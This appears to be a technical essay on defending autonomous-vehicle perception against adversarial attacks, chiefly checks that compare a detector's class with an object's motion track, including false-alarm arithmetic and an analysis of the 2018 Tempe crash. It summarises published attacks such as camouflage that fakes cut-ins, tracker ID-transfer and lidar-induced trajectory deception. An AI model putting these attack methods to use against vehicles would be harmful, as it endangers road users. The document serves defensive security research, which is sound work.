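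The attack on jitter is a weak test. The squares of an angle's cosine and sine add up to 1, so the overall size of the jitter encoding is fixed and an attacker cannot suppress it. Liu and colleagues instead use a formula that penalises the difference between the two encodings, which does not necessarily make the boxes steadier. An attacker who directly targeted the frame-to-frame errors might do better.

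### When motion is the safer guide

Motion indicates an object's class more reliably than appearance when a patch has changed the label but left the boxes accurate, and the object moves in a way that few other classes do. For example, an object travelling at 15 m/s cannot be a pedestrian, even if it looks like one. Liu and colleagues found that TAME energy separated attacked from unattacked objects best for buses and trucks, which change speed and direction slowly. It separated them less clearly for bicycles and pedestrians, whose movements are naturally less regular.

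Motion is much less useful for identifying an object's class at walking pace, as PercepGuard's two misses on the road showed. An object's size could still distinguish a truck from a person, but only if the three-dimensional box is accurate. Partial occlusion or a tracking error can make both the measured size and motion wrong while the detector's label is still right. An attack can also distort the boxes. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) shows that fixed camouflage can make a vehicle's estimated box drift as the viewing angle changes.

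Changing the correct label of an unattacked object creates an error. If every false alarm did this, then with a correction rate of 92.1% and an FPR of 4.1%, switching labels would fix more errors than it caused only if attackers had changed the class of more than about 4.3% of all objects. Real attacks are presumably far rarer. The true break-even point is lower than 4.3% because some false alarms leave the label unchanged, since appearance and motion can favour the same class even when E is above 0.2.

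Relabelling a real pedestrian as a car could be dangerous, whereas relabelling a car as a truck does little harm. In the rerun by Yu and colleagues, PercepGuard showed a bias towards relabelling pedestrians as cars, although it gave the right class for every attacked vehicle. A high overall correction rate can hide such a bias, and Liu and colleagues do not report correction rates by class.

A check can also flag a label as suspect without replacing it. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) proposes such a check for boats approaching a port. A camera supplies the class and radar supplies the motion, so an attack on the camera does not affect the track. The check uses harmless traffic to learn each class's normal limits for speed and rate of approach to the port. It flags a boat that exceeds either limit, and returns no result if the track is too short or the class has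 no limit.

In simulations that used recorded ship positions in place of radar data, the limit on approach speed caught 94% to 95% of boats disguised as recreational craft that headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots. Its false positive rate was 4.3%.

Reifschneider avoids choosing a replacement class because a classifier with a fixed list of classes must assign one to every track, even a track that fits none of them. Liu and colleagues' system has five classes, so it would have to label a horse on the road as a bicycle, bus, car, pedestrian or truck.

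## Attacks that leave class and track in agreement

A class–track check raises an alarm only when an object has both a class and a track and the two conflict. An attack that removes either one, or keeps them compatible, raises no alarm even if the result is dangerous.

### Missing and invented objects

If a patch stops the detector from finding a pedestrian, there is no box, so the tracker starts no track and the check has nothing to compare. If the attack begins after the detector has found the pedestrian, the track ends. PercepGuard compares classes only when a new box arrives, so the end of a track never triggers the check.

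Another kind of check uses the objects' surfaces instead of their boxes. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) follows distinctive points in the image, such as corners and edges. It works out each point's position in three dimensions from successive frames, predicts where the point should appear next, and measures the error. If a box disappears but the points inside it keep appearing where predicted, the object must still be there, and PhyScout raises an alarm. In a test in the Carla simulator, Xu and colleagues deleted the car ahead from the driving software's list of obstacles. The error stayed far below the limit of 10, correctly indicating that the car was still there.

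PhyScout needs an earlier box to select which points to follow, so it cannot help if the attack works from the moment the pedestrian comes into view. A second sensor could help, since a pattern that fools a camera does not stop laser pulses from bouncing back. Running several different detectors at once, as AdROD does in its slower mode, could also help. Neither is certain to work, because Zhang and colleagues survey attacks in which physical objects go undetected by camera and lidar at the same time.

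Invented objects can have a class and a track that agree. Xu and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a pedestrian projected onto the road made Tesla's Autopilot brake. The projected figure has roughly a person's outline and appears larger as the vehicle approaches, as a person standing still would.

PhyScout could expose such a figure by its depth. If the projection covers the road from 10 m to 20 m ahead and the detector takes it for a person standing 10 m away, the points around the head are twice as far away as they should be. Xu and colleagues tested this rule with a false box placed in front of the vehicle. The points inside the box belonged to distant kerbs, so the error immediately exceeded the limit.

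A 2021 method called 3D-TC2 detects false objects in lidar data by comparing each detected object with the positions predicted from earlier motion. A false object that appears suddenly matches no prediction. In preliminary tests, the prototype detected more than 98% of attacks and ran 41 times per second. However, a real car that emerges from behind a van also has no earlier detections, and a false object that moves smoothly might match the predictions after its first few frames. Zhang and colleagues consider a moving false object the more practical threat. Faking an object within 5 m of a modern lidar is difficult, but prediction software can wrongly predict a collision with a false object at medium range and cause hard braking.

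### Classes that move alike

A car and a truck at the same position and speed move identically in the image, so only size and shape can distinguish them. The car 20 m ahead in the earlier examples has a bounding box 90 pixels wide and 75 high. A pickup truck 22 m away that is 2 m wide and 1.9 m high has a box 91 pixels wide and 86 high. Ordinary detection error could account for much of the difference.

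Confusing a car with a truck is mostly harmless, but some vehicles need a different response even though they move like other traffic. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and drivers almost everywhere must make way for an ambulance. If an attacker made the detector label either one an ordinary truck, the track would still be consistent with the label.

Cyclists and pedestrians are a harder case because they look alike from behind and a slow cyclist moves no faster than a runner. If prediction software treats a cyclist as a pedestrian and forecasts 2.6 m of travel in the next two seconds, but the cyclist covers 8 m, the ego vehicle may miscalculate whether its path crosses the cyclist's.

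PhySense, by Yu and colleagues, is the best candidate for detecting these swaps because it also uses texture and size in metres. Most of its errors were confusions between cars and trucks, so it would probably help more when a swap involves a bus than when it involves a pickup.

### Signs and other fixed objects

Fixed objects all share one motion pattern because their apparent motion comes from the ego vehicle's movement. A stop sign would have the same centre in every frame as a speed limit sign mounted in its place. Standard American signs differ a little in shape, as a common stop sign is 30 inches wide and high, while a common speed limit sign is 24 inches wide and 30 high. From 40 m away, that is a difference of 4 pixels in width. In countries with round speed limit signs, this difference disappears. PercepGuard's Carla version puts all traffic signs into a single class, so it could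 not report a swap between them.

A traffic light is even harder to check, because an attack that makes a red light look green changes neither the object's class nor its box, so its track also stays the same.

A picture of a stop sign on a moving truck produces a track that doesn't match its class. If the ego vehicle follows the truck at 15 m/s and the sign stays the same size, the sign must also be moving at 15 m/s, which no roadside sign does. In the road tests, the check flagged every picture of a stop sign that fooled the detector, although there were only about three. The mismatch would disappear if both vehicles were stopped at a red light, because a real sign would also stay the same size.

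The most direct protection for real signs is a map that records them. Zhang and colleagues list a lack of map data as a condition for sign attacks to affect the vehicle's planning. A map cannot confirm a temporary sign at roadworks, and it may be out of date. SCEME could help in these cases by checking whether the sign fits its surroundings.

PhyScout also has a rule for misclassification, which raises an alarm when an object's class changes but the points inside its box stay where the system predicted. In the test, a car's label switched to "bird" and the prediction error hardly changed, as expected if the object is still the same car. PhyScout raised the alarm within 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. The rule works only if the label changes while the vehicle is tracking the object, so it would miss a stop sign that the detector misreads from the first frame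 onward.

Another difficulty with the rule is that detectors sometimes change an object's label without any attack, for example from "car" to "truck", and the points would stay in place then too. Xu and colleagues also edited the class inside the driving software instead of placing a pattern in the scene, and they acknowledge that physical attacks may affect the points differently.

### False paths for correctly labelled objects

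Some attackers want the vehicle to misjudge where an object is going, and for that they do not need to change its class. In tracker hijacking, a parked car may appear to move into the lane. The detector still calls it a car, and cars do move into lanes, so the check finds no conflict. (VOGUES can detect many of these attacks because the car's parts do not move with the false box.)

A small false movement can be enough to mislead trajectory prediction. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed ordinary objects near a parked car so that the lidar software slightly misplaced the car's bounding box. The trajectory software then predicted that the parked car would drive into the ego vehicle's path, so the ego vehicle braked or changed lanes. On nuScenes, the attack produced such false collision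 predictions in up to 63% of cases.

When Lou and colleagues ran PercepGuard against this attack, it flagged 4 of 400 scenes, or 1%. In its designers' own test, it raised false alarms on a higher share of unattacked tracks, 5%. The two tests used different data, and one counted scenes while the other counted tracks, but the four alarms may have had nothing to do with the attack. The boxes usually moved by no more than 1 m and kept a car's dimensions, so they still looked like cars.

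The direction in which the parked car seemed to point was less stable, and sometimes reversed from one frame to the next. Lou and colleagues therefore built a check on heading. A car can turn only as fast as its steering allows, so the largest possible change between two frames is

Δh = v × Δt × tan(θ) / L

where v is the car's speed, Δt the time between frames, θ the largest steering angle and L the distance between the front and rear axles. They set θ to 1 radian and L to 2.5 m, and flagged a scene if at least two changes exceeded the limit. For a car that seems to move at 2 m/s, with frames half a second apart, the limit is 36 degrees. At 10 m/s it reaches 178 degrees, so almost no change could exceed it. The check suits parked and slow cars, which are the targets of this attack, and would need shorter intervals or a tighter steering limit for fast traffic.

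It flagged 178 of the 400 scenes. In those scenes, the software replaced the suspicious states with ones that a real car could have reached. Lou and colleagues also tried two general defences: adversarial training of the prediction software, and MC-dropout, which runs the perception network several times with random parts switched off.

| Defence | Share of scenes with a false collision |
|---|---|
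| None | 40% |
| Adversarial training | 35% |
| Heading check | 25% |
| MC-dropout, five runs | 18% |

MC-dropout worked best but needs much more computation, and adversarial training made predictions slightly less accurate in unattacked scenes. The heading check needs little computation, but Lou and colleagues report no false positive rate with these results, and the attack still succeeded in a quarter of the scenes.

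An attacker can confuse the tracker even when the detector works correctly. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) showed that a person or vehicle can move so that the tracker transfers that person's or vehicle's identity to another object of the same class. In one example, the mix-up makes a pedestrian walking parallel to the road appear to be heading into it.

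In simulation, the attack always succeeded against SORT and succeeded up to 93% of the time against five newer trackers. Simplified movements that a person can perform succeeded up to 45% of the time in the real world. The resulting track joins pieces of two people's paths. Both pieces have a person's shape and speed, so the track classifier should still output "pedestrian".

Comparing the objects' appearance is the natural countermeasure, because two people rarely look the same. Wang and colleagues report that an earlier attack on identities failed against trackers that compared appearance. That attack added false boxes, so its failure does not show that comparing appearance would stop an attack based on real movement.

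### When the tracker uses the class

The check relies on the class and the track being separate evidence. An adaptive patch undermines this by changing both at once, but the vehicle's own software can undermine it too. Zhang and colleagues note that the trackers in Apollo and Autoware, unlike SORT, use the class both to set up tracks and to match new detections to them. A false class can therefore change which boxes end up in the track.

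This matters, for example, when a check needs five boxes and an attack makes a car's label alternate after five correctly labeled frames. The track classifier would output "car" throughout. Both trackers delete a track after one missed frame, but only the second requires the class to match.

| Frame | Detector's class | Boxes in track if the tracker ignores the class | Boxes in track if the class must match |
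|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Car | 1 to 5, classes agree | 1 to 5, classes agree |
| 6–8 | Person | 6 to 8, alarm | 1 to 3, too early to judge |
| 9 | Car | 9, classes agree | 1, too early to judge |
| 10–12 | Person | 10 to 12, alarm | 1 to 3, too early to judge |

With the first tracker, the check raises an alarm in frame 6. With the second, every change of class starts a new track and resets the count, so the check never produces a result for the "person". At the five frames per second used in PercepGuard's training data, three boxes span 0.4 seconds, twice as long as the tracker configuration described earlier needs to confirm an object. The planning software could therefore repeatedly respond to a confirmed person that the check has not yet evaluated.

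Keeping unmatched tracks for longer reduces the problem. If the tracker kept them for two seconds, it could attach the box in frame 10 to the "person" track from frame 8. The check would then have its fifth box in frame 11 and raise the alarm one second later than with a tracker that ignores the class.

Even a steady false label delays the alarm on a car that the vehicle has followed for some time if the tracker starts a new track for the supposed person. The earlier evidence stays with the old track, so the check must wait for five new boxes instead of responding at once.

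It is unclear how often this happens in practice, because Man and colleagues did not test PercepGuard with a tracker that uses object classes. Attackers already have reasons to interrupt an attack. For example, Zhang and colleagues mention that SLAP, the projector attack, switches on and off in short bursts to get past anomaly detectors.

A separate tracker for the check, linking boxes by overlap alone as SORT does, would solve most of this. The driving software would keep its own tracker for planning, and SORT is fast enough that the extra work would be minor. The separate tracker would also record every change of label on what appears to be one object, which is useful evidence. Systems that measure objects in three dimensions need the same caution, because a false label will distort the measured size if the software starts from the average dimensions of the predicted class.

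### False motion that looks plausible

Some recent attacks keep the perceived motion realistic, either to pass a consistency check or because prediction and planning software would ignore erratic motion. Xie and colleagues designed their attack on person-following drones to pass such a check, and a version adapted to PercepGuard almost always got past it. In every flight test, the attack brought drones the team had built close enough to be caught or to crash. Three commercial models were also vulnerable.

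*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) applies the idea to cars. Camouflage on a vehicle made it appear to cut in front of the ego vehicle when it was not. The detector still recognised it as a vehicle, and a real vehicle could follow the false path. Across 220 scenarios from nuScenes, the attack caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases, depending on the type and position of the vehicle. The tests used recorded images with the camouflage added, so the rate on a real road could be lower.

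The false movement also affected planning after only three frames, fewer than the five PercepGuard needs to judge a new track. But a longer track would not help much, because cutting in is normal behaviour for a car.

Lidar or radar could expose the false cut-in by measuring the vehicle's actual position, since the camouflage works on the camera. PhyScout's points might also help. The pattern is fixed to the bodywork, so its corners and edges should follow the vehicle's true path while the box drifts away. Nobody has reported such a test, and PhyScout's threat model excludes large alterations to an object's surface.

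### The argument for a universal defence

Muller, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim for this approach, subtitling *Spatiotemporal Consistency* "A Universal Defense Against Attacks on Autonomous Systems". As with the argument for PercepGuard, the claim is much stronger for attacks that use new methods than for attacks with new goals.

Zhang and colleagues sort attacks on vehicle sensors into 34 types. The class–track check was designed for only one of them, misclassification with a camera patch, though several others concern signs and lights. The number of types does not measure how common or dangerous each is, but a universal defence would have to cover all of them. Some of these attacks falsify the ego vehicle's position, which involves no other object's class or track.

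Broader consistency checks cover more of these attacks. PhyScout, for instance, also compares the vehicle's reported position with the camera images. When Xu and colleagues shifted the reported position sideways by 0.2 m per frame, the error rose to 132, above the limit of 40. They say the system can detect new types of attack "as long as they violate spatio-temporal consistency".

That condition limits the claim. A misread sign violates no law of motion, and neither does a false cut-in if the camera is the only source of evidence. A check strict enough to reject the false cut-in would also reject real ones, because the boxes would be the same. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, the movements are real and every box is correct, so the only error is in how the tracker links the boxes. All seven researchers behind that attack also co-wrote the article that calls consistency a universal defence.

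A defense could still combine several consistency checks, each comparing different evidence: class with track, box with surface points, camera with lidar, and sign with map. Together they would leave an attacker far fewer options than PercepGuard alone, but their false alarms would add up. Five independent checks, each with a false positive rate of 5%, would together flag about 23% of unattacked objects.

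## False alarms and the vehicle's response

Nearly all the objects a vehicle encounters are unattacked, so even a check that rarely makes mistakes will raise mostly false alarms. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, a class–track check flags 50 of every 1,000 unattacked tracks.

### How many alarms are real

If p is the share of tracks whose class an attacker has changed, then

share of alarms that are real = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

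Suppose one track in a million is an attack (p), the true positive rate (TPR) is 99%, and the false positive rate (FPR) is 5%. Among a million tracks, the check flags about one attack and 50,000 ordinary objects, so about one alarm in 50,000 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to be about one in a million. Improving the TPR would add at most about 1% to the number of real alarms.

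BDD100K gives an idea of how often a driver would notice false alarms. According to Man and colleagues, its tracking portion contains about 130,000 objects in 1,600 videos of 40 seconds, or about two new objects per second. If the 5% FPR applied to all of them, the vehicle would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. With an FPR of one in a million, it would raise one about every 137 hours of driving. A company with a fleet could test for such a low rate. If a check raises no false alarms on n independent tracks, its FPR is probably below 3/n, so the test would need about 3 million tracks, or 410 hours of similar traffic, compared with the roughly 5,000 objects PercepGuard's designers used.

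The vehicle can also ignore alarms that would not change how it drives, such as one about a parked car on the far side of the road. If only one object in 50 affects the vehicle's path, and attackers target only those objects, the number of false alarms per real one falls from 50,000 to 1,000.

An average FPR can hide large differences between kinds of traffic. When Reifschneider's check flagged boats that exceeded either limit, the FPR was 4.9% overall but 12.3% for recreational craft, which move less regularly than commercial ships. On the road, pedestrians and cyclists probably move least regularly, so false alarms would be most common for the people a vehicle most needs to recognise.

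### Comparing the labels at every frame

The 5% rate counts one classification per track, but PercepGuard can raise an alarm after any box from the fifth onwards. An average track in BDD100K has about 25 boxes, which allows 21 comparisons. If each had an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one false alarm per track would be

1 − 0.95²¹ = 66%

The true figure should be much lower, because consecutive boxes are alike and the track classifier carries its summary from one frame to the next, so a track classified correctly in one frame will usually be classified correctly in the next. But the chance of at least one error in 21 comparisons can't be lower than the chance of an error in any single comparison. Man and colleagues do not report the chance for all 21.

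Requiring several disagreements in a row removes brief errors. Under the same independence assumption, requiring three would cut the chance of a false alarm from 66% to about 0.2%. The table shows the effect of this wait at five frames per second, the frame rate of PercepGuard's training data.

| Disagreements required in a row | Extra delay (s) | Distance at 15 m/s (m) | Distance at 30 m/s (m) |
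|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 12 | 24 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 27 | 54 |

For comparison, a vehicle that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 16 m to stop from 15 m/s. For a newly detected object, the delay adds to the 0.8 seconds the classifier needs for its first five boxes.

A faster camera shortens the wait for extra frames but makes each one less informative. *TrackShield* (2026), a defence against attacks that overload the tracker, gives 33 to 100 milliseconds as a common time budget for processing one frame. At those rates, nine extra frames would take 0.3 to 0.9 seconds. But if a passing van hides part of a car for half a second, the misleading boxes fill 15 frames at the faster rate and only five at the slower one. The required number of disagreements should therefore be based on a length of time.

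A strict rule about consecutive frames is also easy for an adaptive attacker to evade. If the check requires five disagreements in a row, the attacker can let the correct label return in every fourth frame. A rule that requires three disagreements in the last five frames would still catch this pattern.

### Ordinary causes of disagreement

Waiting does not resolve a lasting disagreement between the detector and the track classifier. For example, a person riding an electric scooter at 7 m/s has the outline of a pedestrian but moves at the speed of a cyclist. The detector may reasonably label the person "pedestrian" while the track classifier labels them "bike", for as long as they stay in view. PercepGuard's five classes for BDD100K do not include scooters.

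Sharp braking causes shorter disagreements, as it did in the tests of the joint appearance and motion model. When the car ahead stops suddenly, the gap closes as it would for a stationary object, and the car's bounding box starts to grow like that of a person standing in the road.

Unfamiliar traffic can cause the track classifier to make errors throughout a journey, as when vehicles drive on the other side of the road. Man and colleagues also point out that objects of the same class move differently in residential areas and on highways. They suggest training a separate network for each setting. The vehicle would then need a reliable way to choose between the networks, such as by using its map.

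Tracking errors give the classifier a false history. If the tracker switches the identities of a pedestrian and a passing car, the pedestrian's track may begin with the car's boxes. Most trackers that use a Kalman filter assume the same amount of noise for every class. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) tested this assumption on nuScenes and found that standard filters made much larger errors than their uncertainty estimates implied. Setting the noise separately for each class substantially reduced identity switches, but it also lets a false class affect the track.

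Sometimes the check raises an alarm because the detector has made an ordinary mistake and the track is right. Such an alarm counts as false in a security test because nobody attacked the object, but it can still help the vehicle avoid a collision. The base-rate calculation therefore understates the check's value as a general safety measure.

### Choosing a response

Man and colleagues recommend that the check send a warning to the planning software rather than an instruction to ignore the object. This avoids the worst outcome of a false alarm, in which the vehicle disregards a real pedestrian. The recommendation does not specify what the planning software should do with the warning.

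When the detector's label disagrees with the class from the track, one simple rule is to treat the object as the more vulnerable of the two classes. Another is to replace the label with the track's class. The result of each rule depends on which class is false.

| Detector's class | Class from track | Real object | Treat as more vulnerable class | Use class from track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Car | Car under attack | Brakes for a person who isn't there | Follows the car normally |
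| Person | Car | Person with a misleading track | Brakes for the person | May fail to brake for the person |
| Car | Person | Person under attack | Gives the person room | Gives the person room |
| Car | Person | Car with a misleading track | Is too cautious around the car | Is too cautious around the car |

When the detector classifies an object as a car but the object's track suggests a person, under both rules the vehicle treats it as a person. If this is a mistake, the vehicle is usually just more cautious than necessary.

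The opposite case, in which an attack makes the detector label a car as a person, is harder. If the vehicle trusts that label on a highway, it brakes hard, as the attacker intended. But replacing the label with the track classifier's is dangerous when attacks are rare. Suppose one track in ten belongs to a person, the track classifier mistakes 1% of these people for cars, and one track in a million belongs to an attacked car. In a million tracks, the replacement rule would relabel 1,000 real people as cars and correct the label of one attacked car.

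A safer rule would replace the label "person" only when the measured motion is physically impossible for a person. An object that keeps pace with the ego vehicle at 30 m/s meets that condition if the speed reading is accurate. At walking pace, the motion does not rule out a person and stopping carries little risk, so the vehicle should keep treating the object as a person.

The planning software can also respond without deciding which class is correct. Both labels usually describe an object at the same place with the same measured velocity, so the vehicle can slow down gently and keep a gap that is safe for either class. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s with another car 30 m behind at the same speed, whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the ego vehicle brakes to a stop at 7 m/s² and the driver behind then brakes equally hard, the cars collide, because stopping safely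 would take a gap of 45 m. If the ego vehicle slows at 2 m/s² and the driver behind responds with 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 4.5 m.

Gentle slowing also helps if a real person is mislabelled as a "car". For example, suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and a person 40 m ahead is about to step into the road. If the vehicle slows at 2 m/s² for two seconds, it will be 14 m from the person and need 9 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s². It will be 10 m away and need 16 m to stop if it keeps its speed for those two seconds.

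However, if the vehicle slowed for every alarm, one false alarm every ten seconds would make it almost unusable. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) observed a mild version of this problem when they tested Interfuser, a driving system with a cautious safety controller, in the Carla simulator. Even without an attack, Interfuser drove slowly and made unneeded stops, and it ran out of time after completing 74% of the route.

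Handing control to a person works only if that person is ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed research on this after a fatal crash and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures. They are worse at noticing failures when the system rarely fails, so a more reliable vehicle may have a less attentive driver. Frequent false alarms would not keep drivers attentive, because drivers would probably learn to ignore them. A driverless vehicle has nobody on board to take over.

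### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB investigated the crash, which involved no attacker. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) with the automated system in control and one operator on board.

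The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Time before impact (s) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
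| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the SUV |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. "Other" objects had no goal, so it predicted that they would stay where they were. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each change of class the software no longer used the positions that showed this.

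Other faults besides the discarded history contributed to the crash. The software could not assign an object the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, so even when it kept a label long enough to build a short history, it predicted that the woman would move along the next lane. The operator was watching a television programme on a phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

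Waiting to confirm a hazard can make a crash more severe. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then held back braking for one second, a feature that ATG called action suppression. ATG had added it because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second the SUV travelled about 19 m. The system gave its first alert 0.2 seconds before impact. At that point it planned only a gradual slowdown, because its design ruled out emergency braking when this could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, full braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph.

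After the crash, ATG changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In ATG's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because the simulation included several changes at once, it does not show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed. ATG also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

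A class–track check could have helped in Tempe only if its tracker had ignored the changing class. The check could then have compared several seconds of movement across the road with the movement expected of a vehicle or a bicycle. It could not have tested the label "other", which has no typical motion. The repeated class changes on one continuous track were themselves a reason to slow down, well before the software could tell what the object was.

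### Vehicles that do not expose classes and tracks

To run the check, a vehicle must make each object's class and bounding boxes available. Preferably, it also builds the tracks without using the class. A version that uses context data also needs a trustworthy speed reading. A conventional system with separate stages already produces most of this.

End-to-end driving systems may not output object boxes and classes. They learn to turn sensor data directly into a path or steering and braking commands, and their parts exchange lists of numbers that need not correspond to objects. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a move towards such systems and divides them into single large models that combine vision, language and action, and systems that keep specialised modules. Some of the modular systems may still output boxes and classes.

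A vehicle could run an ordinary detector and tracker alongside an end-to-end network just for the check. The extra computation would be modest, but an alarm would mean only that an attack had fooled the added detector, and the driving network might still have interpreted the scene correctly. A patch might also fool the driving network without affecting the added detector.

Sahu and colleagues designed their attack detector, AD², for vehicles whose bounding boxes and object classes can't be accessed. It takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. A neural network condenses each image to 64 numbers. One attention module then compares the three views, and another compares the two moments. The detector classifies the input as benign or as one of three attacks: blur caused by sound, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, or faint digital changes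 that create ghost objects.

In Carla, attacks that blurred the images about twice per second reduced the driving score of Transfuser, another end-to-end system, from 100 to 36, and blurring every image reduced it to 0.13. The score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. All the tests used one route.

AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics processor. However, the test included only the three attacks used in training, in the same simulator, and the attackers did not know about AD². Making no errors on the 1,780 benign samples is also compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.17% per sample, or about 120 false alarms an hour at the simulator's 20 frames per second.

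AD² is also unlikely to replace a class–track check against adversarial patches. Like AdvIT, it compares successive images, and a patch that stays on the car need not make them inconsistent. The patch also looks much the same to overlapping cameras. Sahu and colleagues did not test AD² against such patches. They suggest responding to an alarm with a safe halt or a switch to a backup controller, but leave the response and tests on real vehicles to future work.

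There is no public evidence that any production vehicle uses a class–track check, but carmakers publish little about their perception software, so one could be in use. The closest documented practice is from ATG, which changed its test vehicles after the Tempe crash so that they kept an object's track when its class changed. They did not use the track to check the class.
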